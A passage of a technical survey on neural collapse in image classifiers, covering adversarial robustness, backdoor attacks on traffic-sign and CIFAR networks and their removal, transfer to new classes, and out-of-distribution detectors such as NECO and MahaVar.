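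A network can seem robust when the attack is a poor match for it, so a defence needs a strong test. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, designed so that the result depends less on the weaknesses of any single one. Alqithami used it to test networks trained on a hundred ImageNet classes with a penalty on the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. Their accuracy was close to zero at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

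The penalty acts on one ratio and doesn't enforce the simplex or the match between head and centres, so this isn't a test of full collapse. Accuracy near zero at 8/255 also doesn't rule out a small benefit against weaker attacks. In a later set of runs, networks with the same kind of penalty scored about 1.7 to 1.8 percentage points higher on clean images than those without it, so tighter classes can evidently improve ordinary accuracy while leaving a network with almost no protection against attack.

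Alqithami suggests measuring margins, the shift in features under attack and the attack's success rate together in matched networks. This would show whether a geometric penalty had reduced the stretching or only moved the centres apart.

### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor (or trojan) attack, an attacker who controls the training data adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but predicts the target class whenever the trigger is present, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a perturbation later.

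Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, suspected that this would disturb the geometry, because the simplex is symmetric across classes and a trigger affects one class differently from the rest. The clearest evidence comes from GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The table gives their NC1 measure and the share of training images on which the head and the NCC rule disagreed. The last column gives the calculated size of the target class relative to each of the others, assuming all 43 classes started with the same number of images.

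| Share of images poisoned | NC1 measure | Head and NCC rule disagree | Relative size of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.16 | 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 1.35 | 1.7% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 6.9% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 5.06 | 16.8% | 11.8 |

The last column matters because Gu and colleagues moved the poisoned images out of their original classes and into the target class, which made the target class larger. The earlier work on imbalanced data showed that unequal class sizes can distort the geometry without any trigger. One could separate the effect of the trigger from that of class size by adding the same number of clean images to the target class instead.

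The effect was also weaker on other datasets. On CIFAR10, Gu and colleagues saw no significant change in NC1 or NC4, although the lengths of the head's weight vectors became less equal. On CIFAR100, NC1 was 0.892 without poisoning and 0.883 with 5% of the images poisoned, so by that measure the poisoned network had collapsed slightly more. Neither a weak simplex nor a good NC1 value therefore reliably shows whether a network has a backdoor.

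Gu and colleagues then used the simplex to remove backdoors. They replaced the head's weights with a randomly oriented simplex, froze them, and retrained the rest of the network on a small set of clean images. The table gives the results on CIFAR10 with a clean set 5% the size of the training set. BadNets is a simple patch attack, and TrojanNN designs its trigger by analysing the network. The success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class.

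| Attack and network | Success rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a simplex head | Clean accuracy, before → simplex head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet18 | 95.1% | 10.0% | 2.9% | 89.0% → 91.8% |
| TrojanNN, ResNet18 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.04% | 91.2% → 92.4% |
| BadNets, vision transformer | 87.1% | 20.5% | 1.2% | 95.4% → 92.0% |
| TrojanNN, vision transformer | 100% | 100% | 10.8% | 96.7% → 95.3% |

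The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all four cases. The ResNet results are averages over ten trials, but each transformer result comes from a single trial. Other methods sometimes did better. Neural Cleanse, which prunes neurons linked to a suspected trigger, reduced the BadNets attack's success rate to 1.0% on the ResNet and 0.3% on the transformer. It was much less reliable against TrojanNN on the ResNet, where the attack's success rate averaged 41%. The simplex method was also less effective against subtler triggers. When the trigger was an image filter that blurs the picture and turns it grey, the attack's success rate after cleansing averaged 14.9% and varied widely between trials.

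It is unclear whether the simplex itself removes the backdoor, because any new head breaks the connection between the trigger's features and the target class's score. The earlier layers then have to adapt using clean images. Retraining with a random head that isn't a simplex would show how much the simplex's symmetry adds.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that symmetry by itself offers little protection. Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence and fixes the head as a simplex while training on poisoned data. The backdoor still worked on 90.65% of triggered images. They take the slightly lower rate as support for a conflict between backdoors and collapse, but a rate above 90% shows that a backdoor can work well with a perfectly symmetric head. Retraining with a new simplex and clean data then reduced the rate to 2.6%. The method also left a success rate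 of only 0.9% in a network whose training had stopped when it reached zero error, so it doesn't require a long terminal phase.

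## Do collapsed features transfer to new classes and shifted data?

Practitioners often train a network on one large dataset, the source task, and then reuse it for another, the target task. The target may contain new classes. A network trained on cats and dogs has no output for horses, for example, so it needs a new classifier. In other cases, called covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images change, perhaps because they come from another camera or hospital. The old classifier head still has an output for every class, but the feature vectors may no longer fall in the regions it assigns to their classes.

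There are three common ways to adapt a trained network to new classes.

- **New class centres.** Average the feature vectors of a few labelled images from each new class and apply the nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule. This requires no further training.
- **Linear probing.** Train a new linear head on the frozen features.
- **Fine-tuning.** Continue training some or all of the earlier layers on the target images, along with a new head.

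New centres and linear probes can only use information that the features still contain, but fine-tuning can change the features to recover lost information from the pixels.

### A theorem about unseen classes

Galanti and colleagues extended their result on new images to new classes. They treat classes the way learning theory usually treats images, as random draws from a large population, so the source and target classes are two samples from the same population. If the features cluster well for many source classes, they should also cluster well for new ones.

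Clustering is again measured by V, the variance within two classes divided by the squared distance between their centres. With l source classes, the theorem bounds the average V of new pairs of classes by

V_source + (8 + 16v/Δ) · √(2π log l) · R / ((l−1)Δ²) + (1 + 4r/Δ) · 2√(log(1/η)) · v / (√l Δ²)

with probability at least 1 − η. V_source is the average over pairs of source classes, v is the largest variance of any class, r is the greatest length of any feature vector, and Δ is the smallest distance between two class centres. R measures how flexible the set of candidate networks is. For ReLU networks with bounded weights it grows like p√l, where p is the number of feature dimensions. Both correction terms therefore shrink roughly like 1/√l as the number of source classes grows.

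The bound requires two strong assumptions. First, the source and target classes must come from the same population, which is reasonable for a random split of animal species but not for a move from animals to X-rays. Second, Δ must stay well above zero for every pair of classes in the population, including unseen ones, and for every candidate network. If two similar bird species have the same centre in any candidate network, Δ is zero and the bound is infinite. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this separation. Even a perfect simplex on the source classes doesn't, because it fixes only the distances between those classes.

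They also show what a small V means for classification. With k new classes and n labelled examples of each, the NCC rule's expected error is at most

16(k−1) · V · (1 + 1/n)

The 1/n term accounts for the error in estimating a class centre from only n images. If the scatter is equal in all p directions, the last factor shrinks to (1/p + 1/n). With p = 512, using five examples per class instead of one then cuts the bound almost fivefold.

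These bounds can be very loose. With five classes and five examples of each, the general version falls below 100% only if V is under 0.013. Suppose, generously, that all feature vectors have length at most 1, all centres are at least 1 apart, no class has a variance above 0.1, and η is 0.05. The last term of the theorem alone is then 1.73/√l, or 0.22 for 60 source classes. Bringing it below 0.013 would take about 17,700 source classes. If the scatter is equal in every direction, about 500 would be enough, but that figure still leaves out the middle term, which grows with the number of dimensions. So the theorem gives a reason to expect better transfer from more source classes, but it can't be used to predict the accuracy of a real network.

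### Results with one or five examples

Galanti and colleagues tested transfer on image datasets whose classes are split into source and target sets. They trained a residual network on the source classes, froze it, and drew five target classes at random, with one or five labelled images of each. They fitted a new head to these images by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the weights. The experiments therefore test whether the features transfer, but not how accurately the NCC rule classifies with them.

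The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of two earlier methods. Prototypical Networks (2017) classifies by the centres of the new classes and trains its features for that purpose. Distill (2020) trains an ordinary classifier and then a second network to imitate it. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 1 / 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 1 / 5 examples | FC-100, 1 / 5 examples |
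|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 49.4 / 68.2 | 55.5 / 72.0 | 35.3 / 48.6 |
| Galanti and colleagues, basic version | 58.1 / 72.0 | 68.8 / 81.5 | 45.0 / 57.2 |
| Galanti and colleagues, tuned version | 61.3 / 74.7 | 72.4 / 82.9 | 45.8 / 56.9 |
| Distill | 64.8 / 82.1 | 73.9 / 86.9 | 44.6 / 60.9 |

An ordinary classifier's features work on classes it wasn't trained on. The lower scores of Prototypical Networks aren't evidence against using class centres, because that method used a much smaller network.

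The last two datasets, CIFAR-FS and FC-100, also show why the theorem's first assumption matters. Both divide up the classes of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-FS does so at random, as the theorem requires, while FC-100 keeps whole groups of related classes out of the source task. Accuracy is about 26 percentage points lower on FC-100, though part of the gap is probably because its target classes resemble one another more and are harder to tell apart.

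In their main experiment, Galanti and colleagues varied the number of source classes from 5 to 60. With more source classes, the target classes clustered more tightly and five-example accuracy rose, as the theorem suggests. The source classes clustered less tightly because the source task was harder, so the networks that collapsed least on the source classes transferred best. The number of training images presumably grew with the number of classes, which could explain some of the improvement.

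V remained much larger for target classes than for source classes, except on a dataset of handwritten characters. "Collapse generalises to new classes" therefore means that new classes form clusters that are looser than those of the source classes but still useful.

The tuned version's results are weak evidence that very long training can harm transfer. This version uses the network with the best source test accuracy from the first 60 passes through the data, instead of averaging over passes 90 to 100. With the same learning-rate schedule, this raised five-example accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7%.

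### More collapse, worse transfer

Exact collapse removes all differences within a class, which would badly harm transfer. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five. If the network maps every new image to one of two points, no classifier that uses those features can score more than 20% on the original ten-class task.

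They tested a similar case on CIFAR-10.

1. They trained a ResNet18 to separate four kinds of object from four kinds of animal, using 20,000 images and only those two labels.
2. They saved the network at several points during training and measured how far its training features had collapsed.
3. They fine-tuned each saved network on 10,000 other images, now labelled with all eight original classes.
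4. They compared accuracy on 2,000 test images, using the best of several learning rates for each network.

The more collapsed networks scored lower after fine-tuning. The same happened with a small network that first learned to separate odd from even digits and then learned all ten. Hui and colleagues show these results only in a chart, and the digit test had just 100 images, so each image changed the score by one percentage point.

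In the experiment, more collapsed networks were worse starting points for further training. This does not directly confirm the 20% argument, which applies to frozen features, because fine-tuning changes the features and could have restored the lost distinctions. The saved networks also differed in how long they had trained, so something other than collapse may have made the later ones harder to adapt.

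The limit may rarely apply in full to frozen features, because real networks can keep distinctions that are absent from their training labels. Yang and colleagues found this when they merged CIFAR-10 classes.

### How the loss function changes transfer

Another way to vary collapse is to change the training loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with three losses, then tested linear probes on CIFAR-10. One loss, supervised contrastive loss, pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. It acts on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which is discarded after training.

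| Training on the source task | NC1 measure on the source images | Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.001 | 54.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.2% |
| Contrastive, one-layer projection head | 0.792 | 69.9% |
| Contrastive, two-layer projection head | 2.991 | 79.5% |

The most collapsed network transferred worst, and the least collapsed one transferred best. The two-layer projection head probably helps because its output can collapse while the features below it keep more variation. But the losses also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole 25-percentage-point gap to collapse. The two middle rows show that a slightly higher NC1 doesn't guarantee better transfer.

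*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) describes a similar result from Kornblith and colleagues, who found in 2021 that networks trained with losses that separated the source classes more strongly had less transferable features. They measured separation by comparing the angles between feature vectors of the same class with the angles between feature vectors in general. Lowering the softmax temperature reduced separation and improved transfer.

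The network divides the scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 between two scores has the same effect as a gap of 5 at τ = 1. With a lower temperature, the network can therefore reach a low loss without pushing the classes as far apart.

### Scatter that doesn't help

Li and colleagues found that less collapse on the source task went with better transfer only up to a point. In one set of ResNet50s the relation stopped at an NC1 measure of about 1, and in another it still held above 2, so practitioners have no general threshold to aim for. An untrained network shows that looser features don't always transfer better. Its features scatter widely within each class, but they are poor for most tasks because the classes overlap.

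Xu and Liu produced a clearer counterexample by training ResNet50s on ImageNet with an added penalty on the similarity of features within a class. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. They used linear probes on ten target datasets to compare these networks with others trained at different temperatures. The scatter ratio in the table is Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), measured on source images. The last column averages the ten accuracies on the log-odds scale and converts the result back to a percentage.

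| Setting | Scatter ratio | VCI | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on car models | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.796 | 75.4% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| τ = 1 | 1.63 | 0.720 | 77.9% | 60.1% | 79.8% |
| λ = 2.5 | 2.78 | 0.722 | 77.5% | 55.1% | 78.3% |
| λ = 5 | 4.78 | 0.710 | 77.3% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| λ = 10 | 9.96 | 0.665 | 77.7% | 43.6% | 73.3% |

Lowering the temperature loosened the clusters and improved transfer, but somewhat reduced ImageNet accuracy. The similarity penalty loosened the clusters much more but made transfer worse. A network can probably lower such a penalty by spreading image features apart in ways that have little to do with what the images show.

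The VCI column gives the variability collapse index, which Xu and Liu designed to deal with this problem. It is

VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B)

where Σ_T is the total covariance. The index is 0 under exact collapse and 1 if the class centres coincide. It also has a simple meaning for balanced classes whose centres span C−1 dimensions. By their formula for the best squared-error head, the lowest loss that a linear probe can reach is VCI times the loss from ignoring the image and giving every class a score of 1/C. A VCI of 0.72 therefore means that the best such head still leaves 72% of that loss.

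A linear probe can undo any invertible linear change of the features. Such a change doesn't affect VCI, but it can change the original NC1 measure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†). For example, if two features have Σ_B = diag(1, 0) and Σ_W = diag(1, 1), replacing the first feature with the sum of both raises Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) from 1 to 2 but leaves VCI at 0.5. These changes can also affect the NCC rule's decisions, so VCI is better suited to predicting the accuracy of linear probes than that of new class centres.

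Within each group of networks, a lower VCI went with worse transfer. But VCI doesn't fully determine transfer, since the networks with τ = 1 and with λ = 2.5 had almost the same VCI but differed by 1.5 percentage points in average target accuracy. Raising the temperature τ from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy on seven of the ten datasets but raised it slightly on pets, scenes and a collection of everyday objects. Xu and Liu give a single value for each setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

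### Source collapse and target collapse

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible once we distinguish collapse on the source task from collapse on the target task. Collapse on a task means that images with the same label for that task have similar features. A network can show either kind of collapse without the other.

Suppose a network with two features has learned to separate animals from objects, with animals centred at 1 on the first feature and objects at −1. Cats and birds differ only on the second feature, where their centres are δ and −δ, and two kinds of object differ in the same way. Images scatter around these centres with standard deviation s on each feature. The new task is to tell cats from birds using the NCC rule with exact centres.

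| Network | δ | s | Scatter ratio for animals and objects | Scatter ratio for cats and birds | Errors on cats and birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | below 0.001% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 8 | 31% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.08 | below 0.001% |

Network B has collapsed more than A on the source task and transfers far worse, because it has discarded most of the difference between cats and birds. Network C has collapsed the most on the source task, yet it transfers as well as A because the noise shrank along with the difference. The source ratio adds useful variation and noise together, so it can't show whether the useful variation has shrunk relative to the noise. The target ratio can show this, but computing it requires labelled target images.

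Real networks may also keep useful variation in directions that the source head doesn't use. Xu and Liu prove that, if there are more feature dimensions than classes and no direct penalty on the features, within-class scatter can grow without limit in these directions without changing the loss. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, scatter in the space spanned by the class centres fell steadily, while scatter outside that space kept growing. The original NC1 measure includes only the scatter inside the space. A new head could use the variation outside it if that variation is relevant to the target task.

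Li and colleagues directly tested how collapse on the target data relates to transfer. They trained ResNet50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation or adversarial training. The networks whose frozen features were more collapsed on CIFAR-10 gave more accurate linear probes there, and also on datasets of aircraft, textures and pets. Publicly available ImageNet networks showed a similar pattern.

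We would expect this almost by definition, because a linear head can easily separate classes that already form tight, distant clusters. But the correlation was often weaker when Li and colleagues measured collapse and accuracy on the same target dataset than when they always measured collapse on CIFAR-10. The reason for this is less obvious, though collapse on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect the general quality of a network's features.

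CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions and never saw class labels, gave higher probe accuracy on datasets where its features were more collapsed. This result compares datasets for one model, so it shows which tasks are easy for CLIP, not which model to choose. The probe's accuracy on its own training images was much less informative, because probes can memorise small training sets.

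### After fine-tuning, the measure changes its meaning

Li and colleagues conjectured from these correlations that transfer works best when the final features are as collapsed as possible on the target training images. They proposed fine-tuning just one middle layer and adding its output directly to the final features. The table compares this method with two standard ones for a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. NC1 is measured on the target training images.

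| Method | Aircraft: accuracy | Aircraft: NC1 | Pets: accuracy | Pets: NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 44.8% | 19.84 | 90.9% | 1.49 |
| One layer with added connection | 72.6% | 1.23 | 92.1% | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 83.5% | 0.25 | 86.3% | 0.12 |

On the aircraft data, more collapse was associated with higher accuracy. On the pets data, fine-tuning the whole network gave the most collapsed features but the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the conjecture.

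Before fine-tuning, the network has never trained on the target images, so tight clusters are evidence that its existing features suit the task. Fine-tuning pulls those images together by label, and a large network can do this by memorising them. Target collapse is then ordinary training collapse, which is weak evidence about new images. The one-layer method changes only about 7% of the ResNet50's parameters, so it has less room to memorise. Li and colleagues also found that, with few target images, fine-tuning the whole network did worse than freezing the features.

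### Where to cut the network

Features from an earlier layer sometimes transfer better than those from the last layer. In 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues described the tunnel effect, in which the later layers of a deep classifier compress features that are already good enough for the source task. This compression has little effect on accuracy on the source data but lowers it on other data, because the later layers discard distinctions that the source labels don't require, just as network B did with cats and birds.

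Li and colleagues trained linear probes on successive layers of a ResNet34 and a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 as the target. Probes were more accurate on layers whose features were more collapsed on the target images, and collapse predicted accuracy better than layer depth did. The researchers suggest choosing the layer using NC1, a measure of collapse, computed on the target data.

Later layers can also help transfer. In another test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of a vision transformer for CIFAR-100, either keeping the frozen layers above it or removing them. The more layers they removed, the more accuracy fell. Whether the upper layers act as a tunnel that harms transfer therefore depends on the network and the target task.

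### The same classes under different conditions

The theorem on new classes does not cover covariate shift, because it assumes the same kind of images during and after training. Most transfer experiments don't isolate covariate shift either. For example, moving from ImageNet to photographs of textures changes both the classes and the images, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

When the data shift but the classes stay the same, the effect on the NCC rule depends on how the features move. If ten class centres form a regular simplex, each at distance 1 from the global mean, the boundary between cats and dogs is about 0.745 from each of their centres. If a new camera moves every feature vector by 1 in the direction from the cat centre to the dog centre, a collapsed cat image crosses the boundary and the rule classifies it as a dog. The clusters are as tight as before, so a measure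 of collapse computed on the new images would not reveal the problem.

This kind of shift is easy to correct. Averaging the features of a few labelled images per class from the new camera gives centres that have moved by the same amount, so the nearest-centre rule works again. If the mix of classes hasn't changed, one can correct the shift without labels by subtracting the change in the global mean. But if the new camera photographs only cats, the global mean changes even without any shift, and subtracting that change would move the cats to the middle of the simplex, where no class is clearly nearest.

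Shifts that move classes in different directions or make them overlap are harder to handle. Recomputing the class centres can account for the movement, but it can't separate images of different classes whose features have become the same. This can happen when a network relies on a cue, such as JPEG compression in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, that the new conditions remove.

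## Does neural collapse help a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a horse as one or the other. Someone with a few labelled photographs of horses can teach it the new class, but a network in use must first detect that the input is unfamiliar, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input comes from a class or source absent from the training data and, unlike an adversarial image, does not require an attacker.

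### Scores, thresholds and FPR95

A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The score should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The simplest score is the probability of the network's top class. Another common baseline is the energy score, log Σ_c exp(s_c), where s_c is the head's score for class c. It is high when at least one s_c is high.

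A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones, so researchers compare detectors when each accepts the same share of familiar inputs. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Suppose a detector uses the distance to the nearest class centre, and 19 out of 20 new photographs of cats and dogs lie within 0.4 of a centre. Rejecting everything beyond 0.4 keeps 95% of the familiar photographs. If three out of ten horse photographs also lie within 0.4, FPR95 is 30%. A detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, because it would accept familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally often.

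AUROC, another common measure, doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

### What the nearest centre leaves out

The nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule can't reject any input, because every feature vector has a nearest centre. The head's probabilities don't solve this problem either. In an earlier example, the head gave "cat" a 90% probability for an input about eight units from both centres. A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to use information that the NCC rule discards.

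Suppose the centres of three classes form a simplex in the plane of the first two features, with the cat centre at (1, 0, 0) and the global mean at the origin. The nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule assigns all five of these feature vectors to cat.

| Feature vector | Distance to cat centre | Cosine with cat centre | Length | Share of length in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
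| (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.9) | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Only the first vector resembles a typical cat's. The angle can distinguish it from the vector between two classes and the one outside the plane, but not from the very short and very long vectors. The share of length in the plane can distinguish it only from the vector that points out of the plane.

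Collapse makes distances from class centres informative. A distance of 0.81 from the cat centre is suspicious if new cat photographs stay within 0.2 of it, but ordinary if they often lie a full unit away. New images from familiar classes scatter much more than training images, so a threshold based on training distances would reject many ordinary cat photographs. The threshold has to come from held-out images.

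### Detectors built on the geometry

NECO (Ben Ammar and colleagues, 2024) and the Neural Collapse Inspired detector (NCI; Liu and Qin, 2025) both derive their scores from the geometry of neural collapse, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most. Under full collapse, these are the C−1 directions spanned by the class centres.
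2. Project the new feature vector h onto them, which gives Ph.
3. Use ‖Ph‖/‖h‖ as the score. This is the last column of the table.

NCI uses the other two cues from the table, angle and length.

1. Subtract the global mean from h.
2. Take the class that the head predicts, and measure how closely the centred vector points along that class's weight vector. By NC3, this is the direction of the class centre.
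3. Combine this alignment with the length of the feature vector, because unfamiliar inputs often produce short ones.

Mahalanobis detectors measure distance relative to the scatter within classes, as the linear discriminant does. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a term to Mahalanobis++, an existing detector of this kind.

1. Rescale every feature vector to length 1. Mahalanobis++ introduced this step, and the original 2018 version leaves it out.
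2. Compute the class centres and the within-class covariance Σ_W from the training features.
3. For a new input, compute d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class.
4. The Mahalanobis++ score is −min d_c. MahaVar adds α times the variance of d_c over the classes.

The extra term favours inputs close to one centre and far from the others. If an input is about equally far from every centre, the variance of its distances is low. All three versions would fail under exact collapse, because Σ_W would be zero and have no inverse. These detectors therefore depend on the scatter that real networks retain.

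MahaVar and NECO are closely related. For a perfect simplex with centres of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance to centre c is ‖h‖² + 1 − 2h·μ_c, with h measured from the global mean. Only the last term differs between classes, so the variance of the squared distance across classes is 4‖Ph‖²/(C−1), where P projects onto the space spanned by the centres. For feature vectors of length 1, this is a constant times the square of NECO's score. Kim and Yoon compared 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes, and in all 22 the average of ‖Ph‖² was higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

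This also explains a weakness of the variance term. A vector halfway between the cat and dog centres lies in the space of the centres, so after rescaling to length 1 it has the same variance as the cat centre. Only its distance to the nearest centre can show that it is unfamiliar. When Kim and Yoon used the variance alone on ImageNet, AUROC was just 59.9%.

Kim and Yoon prove that familiar inputs have the higher variance under certain conditions. One condition is that the distance from each familiar input to its own class centre is less than half the distance between two centres, so the NCC rule classifies every familiar input correctly. The ImageNet networks of 2020 were far from meeting this condition even on their training images, so the theorem applies to an idealised classifier.

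### Results against simple baselines

Kim and Yoon tested these detectors on publicly available networks. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets. The ImageNet column is also averaged over one convolutional network and two transformers. The nearest-neighbour baseline uses the distance to nearby training images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
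| Top-class probability | 51.3 | 79.9 | 66.4 |
| Energy | 39.8 | 78.3 | 70.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 45.7 | 78.7 | 63.1 |
| NCI, with a filter on feature length | 49.9 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5 | 90.7 | 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 49.6 | 70.3 | 47.4 |
| MahaVar | 45.6 | 68.0 | 44.7 |

The geometric detectors do well on ImageNet, where MahaVar accepts about a third fewer unfamiliar images than the top-class probability does. On CIFAR-10, where one would expect a cleaner simplex, the energy score accepts fewer unfamiliar images than any of them, and NCI is barely better than the top-class probability. On CIFAR-100, even the best detector accepts 68% of the unfamiliar images. Kim and Yoon left NECO out of this comparison.

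Among the Mahalanobis versions, rescaling the features to length 1 helps most, lowering FPR95 on ImageNet by 15.4 percentage points. The variance term lowers it by another 2.7 points. This term requires choosing α, which Kim and Yoon tuned on validation sets that include unfamiliar images. For ResNet-50, the best value was 0.05, and raising it to 0.2 reduced AUROC on the validation data from 92.8% to 89.3%.

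A simplex of 1,000 classes needs at least 999 dimensions. The variance term improved AUROC by about 1.2 points in the two networks with enough dimensions but by only 0.3 points in a transformer with 768, which fits the theory. Three networks are too few to establish that the number of dimensions caused the difference.

### Controlling collapse during training

A good score for a geometric detector doesn't show whether more collapse would have improved it. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) investigated this in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* by comparing layers within a network and by changing the training to produce more or less collapse.

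One experiment used a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. For each layer, it measured NC1 on the training classes, the error in detecting unfamiliar images (FPR95), and the transfer error, which is the error of a probe trained on the layer's features to recognise new classes. Over four unfamiliar datasets, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. A high NC1 means little collapse, so the more collapsed layers tended to be better for detecting unfamiliar images and worse for transfer.

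These correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse, because collapsed layers are mostly late layers, which also differ from early ones in what they compute. Harun and colleagues also rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst 1. This makes the datasets comparable, but readers can't tell whether the gap between the best and worst layers was one percentage point or forty.

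To get good results on both tasks, they divided the network into an encoder, whose features serve for transfer, and a projector placed between the encoder and the head, whose features serve for detection. They kept the encoder from collapsing with the penalty

−(α/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z_n − z_i‖

where z_n is the encoder's feature vector for the nth of N images in a batch, rescaled to length 1. The penalty grows without limit as an image's features approach those of its nearest neighbour. With their setting of α = 0.05, halving all these distances adds about 0.035 to the loss, so the push is gentle.

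This penalty estimates entropy, a measure of how widely the features spread. Harun and colleagues prove that the entropy falls without limit as the classes shrink to points, which justifies using the penalty to prevent collapse. The proof doesn't concern unfamiliar inputs, so it gives no reason to expect collapse to help detect them.

Harun and colleagues set the weights of the projector's two layers to simplex matrices and froze them. The projector also rescales its output to length 1. A standard square simplex matrix only subtracts the mean of the coordinates and slightly rescales the result, so it doesn't pull images of the same class together by itself. The encoder and head have to adapt to it during training. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with a method that doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

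They used the energy score for detection. The errors in the table are averages over eight unfamiliar datasets.

| Network | Features | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 0.77 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| | new encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| | new projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 1.11 | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| | new encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
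| | new projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | ordinary network | 2.47 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| | new encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| | new projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

Within each modified network, the projector is more collapsed, detects unfamiliar inputs better and transfers worse, so the design works as intended. However, accuracy on the original classes falls by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

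Comparisons with the ordinary networks fit the explanation less well. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 were more collapsed than the new encoders but were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The projector of the small transformer, ViT-Tiny, was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary version but detected them better. The baselines were also weak. Random scores have an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score did about as well as chance on the ordinary VGG17 and worse than chance on the ResNet18. Much of the almost 30-point improvement is due to their weakness.

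Harun and colleagues also report results for nine variations of the modified VGG17. The table lists these and the main version, from the most collapsed projector to the least.

| Version of VGG17 | Projector NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Head also fixed as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No entropy penalty | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.5% |
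| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Stronger entropy penalty | 0.428 | 65.9% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No rescaling to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.07, or 0.19 without the one-layer projector. Fixing the head as a simplex produced by far the tightest clusters but made detection worse. The strong relation seen across the layers of one network therefore almost disappears across versions of that network, so a practitioner can't use NC1 to predict which version will detect unfamiliar inputs best.

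The transfer gain also has more than one source. With batch normalisation, the encoder's transfer error was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary VGG17's. The entropy penalty lowered the error from 44.6% to 41.9%, so it mattered less than the choice of normalisation.

Some of the remaining detection errors may come from test photographs that show familiar classes. The main version accepted 42% of the flower photographs, but 76% of the pets and 99% of the aircraft. The training classes include Chihuahuas, boxers and aeroplane wings, yet the benchmark counts it as a mistake when the network accepts a photograph of a Chihuahua from the pet collection.

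### Rescaling features to length 1

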